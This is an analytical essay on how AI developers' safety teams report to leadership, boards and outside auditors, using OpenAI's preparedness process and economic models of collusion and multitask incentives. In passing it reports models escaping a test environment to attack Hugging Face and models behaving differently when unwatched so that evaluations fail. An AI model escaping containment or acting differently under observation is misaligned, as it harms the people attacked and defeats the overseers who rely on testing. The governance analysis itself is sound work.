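# Internal AI safety teams and their duties to company leadership and outside auditors

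## Who internal safety teams answer to

An internal AI safety team is a group of employees at an AI developer who look for dangers in the company's models. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, they watch how it behaves in use, and they build safeguards against the dangers they find. The company pays the team, and its managers rely on the results when they decide what to train and release. Outside auditors and regulators want the same results because few people outside the company see an unreleased model.

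This arrangement became a pressing issue in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated from outside. At the end of September, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The document signalled no government regulation for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. By then, Anthropic had arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Shortly before those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety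 researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical point of contact, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Companies were thus promising outsiders a closer look at their safety work just as safety staff's freedom to discuss it came into dispute. Outsiders can do little without that staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, NPR reports, while under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

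### The parties

A developer's safety function consists of the employees who test models, monitor them and build safeguards. Their reporting line is the chain of people who appoint, direct, pay and can dismiss them. At OpenAI, which has published enough of its procedure to serve as an example, that line runs through research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head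 of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff now look after different risks.

The board of directors is above the managers and can replace the chief executive. Its weakness is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, as Schuett points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, which oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

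Assurance staff have a different job from safety staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. A safety researcher tests whether a model can break into a network, and assurance staff check whether that test would have caught the ability and whether anyone acted on the result. Assurance is usually done by an internal audit team, which reports to the board and takes no part in the work it examines. Schuett found no public sign of such a team at the specialised AI laboratories in 2022. Large technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. Schuett, and Gomez and colleagues, have since set out how AI developers might use internal audit.

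External auditors examine a developer's systems, practices or safety claims from outside the company. The term is loose in this field. For example, METR describes itself as a research organisation, but *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) counts it as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate their models.

Regulators deal with companies and seldom with individual employees. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Irish company's directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. A safety researcher may supply every fact in a filing without having any personal duty to the regulator.

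### From a failed test to an outside report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what happens if a new model, in a test before release, carries out a complete cyberattack on reasonably well-defended computers with no human help. The company's later governance framework still refers readers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework*.

Many of OpenAI's evaluations are automatic, and each of these has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. The staff who run the tests put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. They have considerable discretion over how hard to push the model for its best performance and which caveats to attach. Schuett (2023) warns that when the people who build a model also evaluate it, their strong incentive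 to release it quickly may lead them to play down a worrying result, consciously or not.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may include outside experts. A score above the indicative threshold is not decisive, because the group weighs all the evidence together. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the "High" level, which the hypothetical model has probably reached. For a model at the "Critical" level, it needs those safeguards during development too.

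Staff then write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

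The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The people best placed to advise the chief executive against a release therefore depend on the chief executive for their seats.

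Within the company, only the board can overrule that decision, either by reversing it or by ordering a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI promises the committee routine "visibility into processes", which seems to be less than notice of every recommendation the chief executive rejects. Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material, and may report suspected breaches of the framework.

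Outsiders receive a safety team's findings in documents issued by the company. For a major release, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise these to protect intellectual property or safety. For models covered by its governance framework, it also documents its risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report to meet its obligations under EU and Californian rules.

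An external auditor might test the same capability and publish separately, but OpenAI largely controls whether there is an outside report. Under its 2025 framework, it brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when suitable evaluators are available. It may also keep some influence over the text. Under the terms thezvi quotes from OpenAI's November 2026 arrangement with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

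The people who ran the test cannot stop the release at any point on this route. They have the most influence over what the first report contains, and after that they depend on others to pass the finding on.

### The three lines model

Other industries have a standard model for describing who checks whom. Its exact origin is unclear, but Schuett traces the first explicit mentions to 2003 and its spread to the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters of the respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The current version, the three lines model, comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association.

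People in the first line make the product and manage its risks as part of their job. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train and ship models, and the managers above them. Second-line staff oversee the risks by providing expertise, writing policies, monitoring, testing, and challenging the people who make the product. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and answers to the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditors without managers present.

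Most AI safety work falls under the first two of the IIA's lines. Engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are doing first-line work, because they are building part of the product. Colleagues who measure dangerous capabilities or judge whether the safeguards suffice are doing second-line work, which the IIA says includes testing, analysis and advice on risk. The IIA treats the lines as roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, can do both kinds of work.

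A developer can have its head of safety report directly to the board, a reporting line that the IIA allows and regards as a source of some independence. But the IIA also holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line, because their advice is an integral part of management's decisions. Internal auditors must decline to give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible. By that rule, a team that built a safeguard cannot give assurance on it. Schuett mentions a halfway case, in which a separate team tests a model before release with prompts that the developers have never seen. This puts some useful distance between the testers and the builders, but testers who still work for management remain in the second line.

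Outsiders nonetheless tend to use the safety team's results as though they came from the third, largely because they have little else to use. Gomez and colleagues find that assurance at AI developers is still mostly limited to outside tests of particular capabilities and certificates for information security. They see little evidence that anyone provides assurance on a developer's governance as a whole or on its compliance with its own safety framework. Developers publish system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but these can include few details of how they reached the results, according to NPR. A regulator who reads in a system card that the safeguards are adequate is reading management's opinion of its own work. That opinion may be correct, and the people who formed it may know the model better than anyone else, but the regulator still lacks a view from someone who had no part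 in the decision.

There is little evidence on how much a proper third line would help. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The research he did find covers only internal audit. It includes a survey of 37 chief audit executives in Germany, which suggested that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Critics of the model object that overseers are too close to the people pursuing profit, that they may not realise they see only what those people choose to show them, and that dividing responsibility among several groups leaves nobody really in charge. Schuett takes these shortcomings seriously but does not think they call the whole model into question. He may be right, but without better evidence that the model reduces risk, it is more useful for describing who checks whom than for improving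 safety.

### Principals, agents and dual accountability

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a principal. The principal's problem is that the agent usually knows more and may want something else. Schuett treats the board as the principal and the executives as its agents. The executives know the company's risks and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that assessment.

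The same relation exists one level down, between executives and safety staff. The executives are the principals, and they know less than the staff do about what a test showed. An outside auditor or regulator who asks those employees for evidence starts to resemble another principal. An employee or team with a duty to report to both the developer's leadership and such an outsider is under dual accountability.

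Few safety researchers at AI companies seem to answer formally to both their employer and an outside body. Their contracts are with the company, and regulators also deal mostly with the company. Many of them are in a looser version of this position, where an outsider depends on their candour but cannot require it, while their employer can reward or dismiss them.

### Three meanings of "conflict"

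Suppose a safety researcher thinks the safeguards on a cyber-capable model are too weak. The head of research disagrees, and the company releases the model and tells an external auditor that the safeguards are adequate. Many people would call this a conflict, but they could mean quite different things by it.

A conflict of interest arises when someone has a personal stake that could bias their judgment. For example, a head of research might hold shares that a successful release would make more valuable. Such a stake gives others less reason to trust the judgment, but it does not show that the judgment was wrong. Outsiders have stakes too. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. NPR reports that Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.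 Disclosing the stake helps, as does giving the decision to someone without one.

A safety researcher may also face a conflict of duties. Suppose an auditor asks her how a safeguard works, but company policy forbids her to say, and she cannot answer honestly without revealing it. She could not satisfy both parties, even if she owned no shares and had no ambition. Disclosing her finances would not help, so someone has to decide in advance which duty gives way. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have involved such a conflict, though the facts are disputed. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, when talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express) includes a company statement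 that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information.

The remaining possibility is that the researcher and the head of research honestly disagree about the risk. OpenAI's test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about what is sufficient. The science is unsettled enough to allow this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The two statements are compatible, but someone who gives more weight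 to Selsam's will want more proof before a release than someone who gives more weight to Mallen's. Better tests might resolve the disagreement, though new pay rules or a clearer confidentiality policy would not. Until those tests exist, a written record of the dissent would at least let the board and the auditor know about it.

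## Where management and outside auditors want different things

A developer's managers and its outside auditors both lose badly if a dangerous model passes testing and causes a catastrophe. The company may lose its customers and its chief executive, and the auditor who passed the model may never find another client. They also share a commercial interest in trustworthy testing. A bank that wants to buy an AI system usually can't test it for hidden dangers, so it should pay more for one that somebody trustworthy has tested. The company's own assurance is less useful to the bank, because a company with a bad product would say the same.

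An audit has this value only if the auditor is free to report bad news. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when the client does not commit in advance to an audit, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be totally useless, even if the penalties for fraud are severe. Managers therefore have good reason to want strict auditors in general, but much less reason to want one when their own model has just failed a test.

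The fear of catastrophe that management and outside auditors share is also weaker than it looks, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company. Other people bear any harm beyond that. A manager who counts only the company's losses will accept risks that someone who counts everyone's losses would refuse.

### From the release date to trade secrets

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of AI companies that seem to break or weaken their own safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases. It is a critic's account but includes some of the companies' replies.

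Delay loses a developer sales and lets competitors catch up, but it barely affects the auditor. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". An auditor judging whether one model is safe has no reason to consider competitors. Kaplan's point is also about safety, since the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on. The same pressure, on a smaller scale, limited SecureBio to four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. More time would have improved the evidence but set OpenAI back.

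Managers and auditors can also disagree about what needs testing. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of symbolic reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but rests mostly on the timing. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, an auditor cares about what the product can do, and that had changed a great deal.

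xAI drew the boundary differently. Its framework said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. An outside auditor would probably have wanted that exception in writing before the test.

Managers care about a severity rating because of its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. OpenAI gave its first "High" cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, also released in February 2026, but disputed what the rating required.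 Gallagher argues that it should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it cannot robustly evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and found it unambiguous. No independent party had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

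A company has reason to make only public promises it is sure it can keep, while an auditor needs promises specific enough to tell whether they have been broken. When California's frontier AI law was about to take effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find it compliant, but would learn little about safety. Gallagher cites a reasonable defence of brief legal commitments from the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That argument only concerns what the law should require, and a company can always publish more.

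Disputes over trade secrets are harder to resolve because both sides can be acting in good faith. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model did well on a safety test because similar questions were in its training data. To find out, she needs to know what was in the data, which may be among the company's most valuable secrets. She may also work for the company's competitors, as METR has done for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material from its reports, but not material that is merely unfavourable. This rule works well unless a sentence is both confidential and unfavourable, as one about contaminated training data would be.

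### When the outsider's aims are the distorted ones

Outsiders don't always want the right thing either. A watchdog group needs attention, and it gets more from a broken promise than from a kept one. Gallagher lists xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, in a section headed "Ignoring the rules", with "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". xAI's threshold was for the rate of lying, so the 49% makes sense only as a rate of lying, and on that reading the model complied. A reader may well be suspicious of a result so close to the threshold, but it is still odd to list a model that passed among models that ignored the rules.

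The way people assign blame can lead to excessive caution. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a model that is good at finding software flaws may go on sale. If she allows it and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, she will be named in an inquiry. If she holds it back for a year, an attack that the model would have helped prevent may shut down another hospital, but nobody will trace that to her. She can lean towards delay even if she wants very much to do her job well. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, note a related complaint that government agencies pursue narrow mandates at the expense of other agencies' goals.

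An auditor could also invent or exaggerate a danger. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out that a supervisor who can manipulate evidence without help may frame the people he checks and blackmail them. They add that economists did not seem to have studied this problem yet. Paying auditors a bonus for each danger they find would make the problem worse. Outside auditors can also be too lenient, as METR's reliance on the companies for access and Accenture's business with Anthropic suggest.

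### Common agency

Economists have studied such problems for decades, mostly with firms, salespeople and inspectors in mind. Bernheim and Whinston use the term "common agent" for someone whose choices affect several principals with conflicting wishes. One of their examples is a brand manager who answers to the marketing and financial vice-presidents, who each have some control over her pay.

In this model, the principals do not cooperate, and each cares only about his own expected gain. Each announces what he will pay the agent for every possible outcome. The agent sees all the offers, then chooses an action or walks away. The principals can't see her action, but they all see the outcome. She cares about the total payment, not who pays it.

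Because the agent cares only about the total payment, any principal can adjust his own payments to offset the others' offers and set a new total. The arrangement is therefore stable only when no principal wants a different total. This means the principals get whatever the agent ends up doing at the lowest possible joint cost, because if they were overpaying, one of them would change the scheme and keep the saving.

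The principals may still get less effort from the agent than they would want if they acted together. Bernheim and Whinston show that this happens when the result depends on her effort, she dislikes risk, and getting more effort from her means making her pay more uncertain. With J principals, each counts only 1/J of the gain from extra effort but the full extra cost of encouraging it. They settle at a point where a little more effort would still raise their joint net gain, at a rate equal to (J − 1) times the required rise in the pay scale, averaged over the possible outcomes. With one principal, J − 1 is zero and no such gain remains, but with two, some remains because neither will pay for the extra effort alone.

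If managers and an outside auditor could both reward a tester for a thorough test, then based on the model, each would probably leave the other to pay part of the reward. Bernheim and Whinston offer two remedies for principals who cannot cooperate directly. Someone else could pay the principals according to the outcome, without dealing with the agent. Or the principals could pay an intermediary, who alone contracts with the agent. This works only if the principals can't also make side deals with the agent. For AI testing, the second remedy would mean moving the testers to a separate organisation that both parties fund, since a developer can't realistically stop paying its own employees.

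The model fits a safety researcher's present job poorly. The auditor does not pay her, so management alone sets her pay. The auditor also may not see the outcome and may depend on her to describe it. She probably cares about things other than money. The company itself is a better example of a common agent. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of a firm that several levels of government tax and try to influence at once. A developer that has to satisfy California, the European Union and its investors is in a similar position, and each of them may hope that another will take on the burden of making it careful.

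### Work that nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a single employer whose employee has several tasks, using teachers as an example. Critics expect teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Some may also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

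In the model, the employer can measure the result of one task, with some error, and cannot measure the other at all. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus at rate α for each unit of measured result. As long as the employee puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate, in slightly simplified notation, is:

α = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + rcσ²)

V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The employee withdraws k units of unmeasured effort for every extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, r is her dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra measured effort becomes a burden to her, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. The numerator would be V₁ if there were only one task, but with two the employer has to subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces.

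Suppose that V₁ is 3, V₂ is 4 and k is 0.9. The top line is then 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so a bonus would do more harm than good even if the measurement were perfect. A negative bonus is no use if the employee can lower her own score on purpose, which leaves a fixed salary. A fixed salary works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume, sensibly, that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

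The managers of a safety team can count finished evaluations and missed deadlines, but they can't easily measure how hard a tester tried to make the model misbehave, or what she would have found with another week on one odd result. A bonus for finishing on time would therefore encourage testers to do less of the work that an outside auditor most wants done. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer could have one group run the standard tests and another, on flat salaries, look for dangers that nobody has listed. Splitting the jobs does not help within a single test, because the person running it can always work faster by being less careful.

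Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary businesses. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned stores typically received no explicit incentive pay. This evidence fits the theory well, but in all these businesses the employer wanted the unmeasured work done.

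That assumption is the weak point for AI. If managers value a thorough search for danger less than the auditor does, they have less reason to stop paying bonuses for speed. Even on a flat salary, a tester who owns shares in the company can still gain from an early release. And for a disaster that may happen once or never, past results are almost no guide to how careful anyone was.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should restrict employees' outside activities most tightly where their main work is hardest to measure. This conclusion does not extend to safety staff talking with auditors, though a company could use it to justify forbidding them to talk to outsiders. In the model, the outside activities benefit only the employee, like private telephone calls during office hours, whereas a conversation with an auditor mainly benefits other people.

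### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

So far this section has not considered payments for silence. Kofman and Lawarrée credit Jean Tirole, in 1986, with the first study of bribes in a hierarchy made up of a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who checks the agent. Their own model shows in a few steps how such bribes work.

The agent knows his job is easier than the principal thinks, and keeping this secret earns him, say, $100. The principal hires a supervisor, who learns the truth and can prove it. The agent will pay the supervisor up to $100 for a false report. To outbid him, the principal must offer $100 for a true one, which is all the money the principal would save by learning the truth. The supervisor then reports honestly, but the principal is no better off.

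Their remedy is to send two supervisors at once and keep them from communicating. If the reports differ, the principal rewards the one who has proof and punishes the other. The agent must now bribe both out of the same $100, so he can offer each no more than $50. If the reward and the punishment are both above $50, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so a principal might prefer to send a second only occasionally and make up for it with harsher punishments. Kofman and Lawarrée find that this does not work on its own, because the agent can bribe the second supervisor too. The principal also has to create uncertainty by sometimes telling a supervisor that a colleague has already visited. A supervisor who hears this knows he can collect a reward for exposing the colleague, so he asks for a larger bribe than the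 agent would find worth paying.

In AI, the public or a regulator can be treated as the principal, the executives as the agent and the safety team as the supervisor. The executives stand to gain an early release, and they don't need to offer anyone money to get it. Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and the person he monitors can collude without any side deal. The monitor must expect future benefits from the relationship, and the other party must have power over those benefits and a credible threat to use it. OpenAI's leadership has that kind of power over the company's Safety Advisory Group because it appoints the members. Outside evaluators who hope to be invited back are in a similar position. According to Acemoglu, the threat's credibility depends on how the principal will interpret a disagreement between the monitor and the person he monitors. If a board treats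 a dispute between executives and safety staff as a sign that the staff are doing their job, the executives presumably have less to threaten them with.

Tirole's hierarchy assumes that the supervisor learns the truth without error and can prove it. This assumption fits safety teams least well, because they often can't do that. Two honest teams could test the same AI model and disagree, and a rule that punished whichever had less proof would teach testers to keep their doubts to themselves. The hierarchy also needs a principal who hires the supervisor and wants the truth, but the public doesn't hire safety teams, and the people who do may not always want to know. *La collusion dans les firmes* (Vafaï, 2015) extends the standard model to cover collusion between the principal and the supervisor, and concludes that a firm does best to deter every kind of collusion. A firm can follow that advice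 if its principal is willing, but if the board would rather not hear about a danger, someone outside the firm has to deter the collusion.

### A cheap internal auditor and an honest external one

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) comes closest to addressing the choice between internal and external checks. In its model, shareholders use reports from imperfect audits to decide how to treat a manager who knows more about the business than they do. An internal auditor costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor is expensive but never colludes.

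Kofman and Lawarrée find that shareholders should not punish a dishonest manager as severely as possible, because a larger punishment gives the manager reason to offer the internal auditor a larger bribe. A manager who faces a $1 million punishment has reason to offer up to $1 million to avoid it, and one who faces a $10 million punishment can offer ten times as much. The shareholders then have to spend more to keep the auditor honest. Severe punishment is still useful, since auditors are worth having only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose. It may also be best for the shareholders to send in the external auditor at random, so that a manager who bribes the internal auditor can't be sure the bribe will work.

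Random audits are an attractive idea for AI, but present practice is far from random. OpenAI decides when to bring in outside evaluators, so it usually knows when to expect an evaluation. The burdens differ too. Internal checks take up the time of scarce researchers, while an external audit delays the developer and exposes its secrets, in addition to the fee. The 1993 model also assumes that the external auditor is honest, an assumption Kofman and Lawarrée dropped in their later model with two supervisors. Most importantly, the shareholders in the 1993 model design the system and are the ones the manager cheats. An AI developer's shareholders profit from an early release, while the people whose hospital loses its computers to a cyberattack are not party to the contract.

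### When an employee reports

The bribery models have a counterpart in the choice that faces an employee with a damaging finding. Let L be the career loss she expects if she reports it, B the personal benefit of reporting, q the chance that somebody discovers it if she suppresses the finding, and F the penalty she then pays. Reporting leaves her with B − L, and silence with an expected loss of qF. She therefore reports when:

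L − B ≤ qF

If discovery is certain and she gives up only a bribe by reporting, this becomes Kofman and Lawarrée's condition that the punishment must be at least as large as the bribe.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $300,000 in lost pay and prospects, B is $50,000 and F is $500,000. The net cost of reporting is $250,000, so she will speak up only if she thinks the company's secret has at least a 50% chance of coming out (q ≥ 0.5). Legal protection that halves L to $150,000 would cut the net cost to $100,000 and the required q to 0.2. To get the same result from penalties alone, a legislator would have to raise F to $1.25 million. Without the legal protection, if F were below $250,000, she would stay silent even if she were certain the secret would come out.

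Heavier penalties can also cancel their own effect, for much the same reason as in Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model. Suppose a new law doubles F to $1 million and also raises the penalties for managers, who may then retaliate harder because they have more to fear. If L rises to $550,000 as a result, the net cost of reporting is $500,000 and q must still be 0.5. Protecting the employee first is probably safer, provided that the protection works.

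The formula leaves out much of what decides a real case. Some people would report even if q were zero, because they couldn't live with staying silent, and others would keep quiet out of loyalty at almost any q. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, examine a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If the principal tolerates collusion instead, the dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent. Employers and regulators have a similar problem, because they can't see who would act on conscience.

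The employee's estimate of q also varies, rising with the number of colleagues who know about the finding and falling if the company keeps few records. She may weigh a career loss next month more heavily than a penalty that might come years later. She could avoid deciding whether to suppress a result by never running the test.

The formula's most serious omission is honest doubt. It applies to a tester who knows she has a damaging finding. But she may have one alarming result in forty attempts, a plausible theory that the test was faulty, and a manager who sincerely believes that theory. If she decides the result was a fluke, she won't think she is suppressing anything, so she won't consider L or F. Another week of testing by someone with no stake in the release date would help her more than any change in the penalties.

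## Reporting lines, pay and the power to overrule

The risk a safety researcher takes by reporting a danger depends on who sets her pay, who can dismiss her and who can change what she has written. If the head of research decides next year's share grants, she knows without being threatened that a report could reduce hers.

It also matters whether a manager overrules the safety team's advice or its findings. If an executive reads that a model can break into company networks and releases it anyway, the finding stays on record, and a director or an auditor can ask about it later. If the executive instead persuades the team to call the result inconclusive, nobody outside that discussion knows there is anything to ask about. Managers may have good reasons to reject advice, such as a safeguard the team did not know about, but if they doubt a test result, they should ask for another test rather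 than a change to the reported finding.

### Four places for a safety team

A company can put its safety team under the head of research, the chief executive or a board committee, or in a separate risk office. The table shows who would usually hold each power, though a board can reserve any of them for itself.

| Place | Who appoints and sets pay | Who approves dismissal | Who can overrule a finding |
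|---|---|---|---|
| Under the head of research | Head of research | Head of research | Head of research, before anyone else sees it |
| Under the chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Separate risk office | Chief risk officer for the staff, chief executive for the chief risk officer | The same people, sometimes with the board's consent | Chief risk officer; the chief executive can reject the advice and put pressure on the officer |
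| Under a board committee | The committee for the team's head, who appoints the staff | The committee for the team's head, who can dismiss staff | The team's head or the committee; managers can only dispute it |

A safety team under the head of research sees models during training, shares the researchers' tools and can often get a problem fixed without a formal dispute. OpenAI moved its safety teams under its head of research in July 2026. But the head of research is also responsible for the research schedule and computing budget, and safety work takes up time and computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. The head of research, whose main job is to produce better models, has to decide whether the monitoring is worth that overhead.

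Moving the team under the chief executive stops the head of research from editing its findings and brings disputes to someone with authority over both sides. But the chief executive has promised investors a product and usually has less time than the head of research to understand why a test result is worrying, so the team's reports could go unread.

A separate risk office gives safety staff a boss whose own performance doesn't depend on releasing models. When Schuett looked at the leading developers, none seemed to have a chief risk officer, and he could not tell whether any had a central team responsible for all the company's risks. Such an office is only as independent as its head, so if the chief executive can replace the chief risk officer at will, the safety staff gain little more than another layer of management. Requiring the board's consent to that dismissal would add almost no burden.

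Reporting to a board committee offers the most protection from managers, but it suits the people who check safety work more than the people who do it. Engineers who build safeguards need decisions every day, which part-time directors can't provide. A committee that tried would be managing part of the product, and the company would need someone else to check the committee's work. The more workable arrangement is to keep the safety function inside management, put the assurance function under the board, and let the head of safety go to the board without asking permission.

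### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group in the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, to help the leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. By April 2025 the company had consolidated "all governance" under the group, a spokesperson told Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson said she made all the decisions about which safeguards the evaluations called for, although the leadership could still reject the group's recommendations.

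The version of the framework that OpenAI published that month did not name the group's members, so outsiders could not check whether they had other jobs that depended on an early release. Insiders may not have known much more. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is a single anonymous account, but safety researchers can hardly object to a broken promise if they don't know the company made it.

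The same report describes two changes at the top of the Preparedness team in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time. The report doesn't show that either man had displeased anyone, and Candela sounded delighted to be writing code again. Still, the changes point to a gap in any rule that covers only dismissal. A chief executive who needs the board's consent to fire the head of safety, but not to reassign them, can remove them from the role without the board's consent.

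The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board was not very independent when it began in May 2024, because its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several of the staff he managed. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. A spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left. The change improved the committee, since its most important power is to reverse decisions that Altman has made or delegated.

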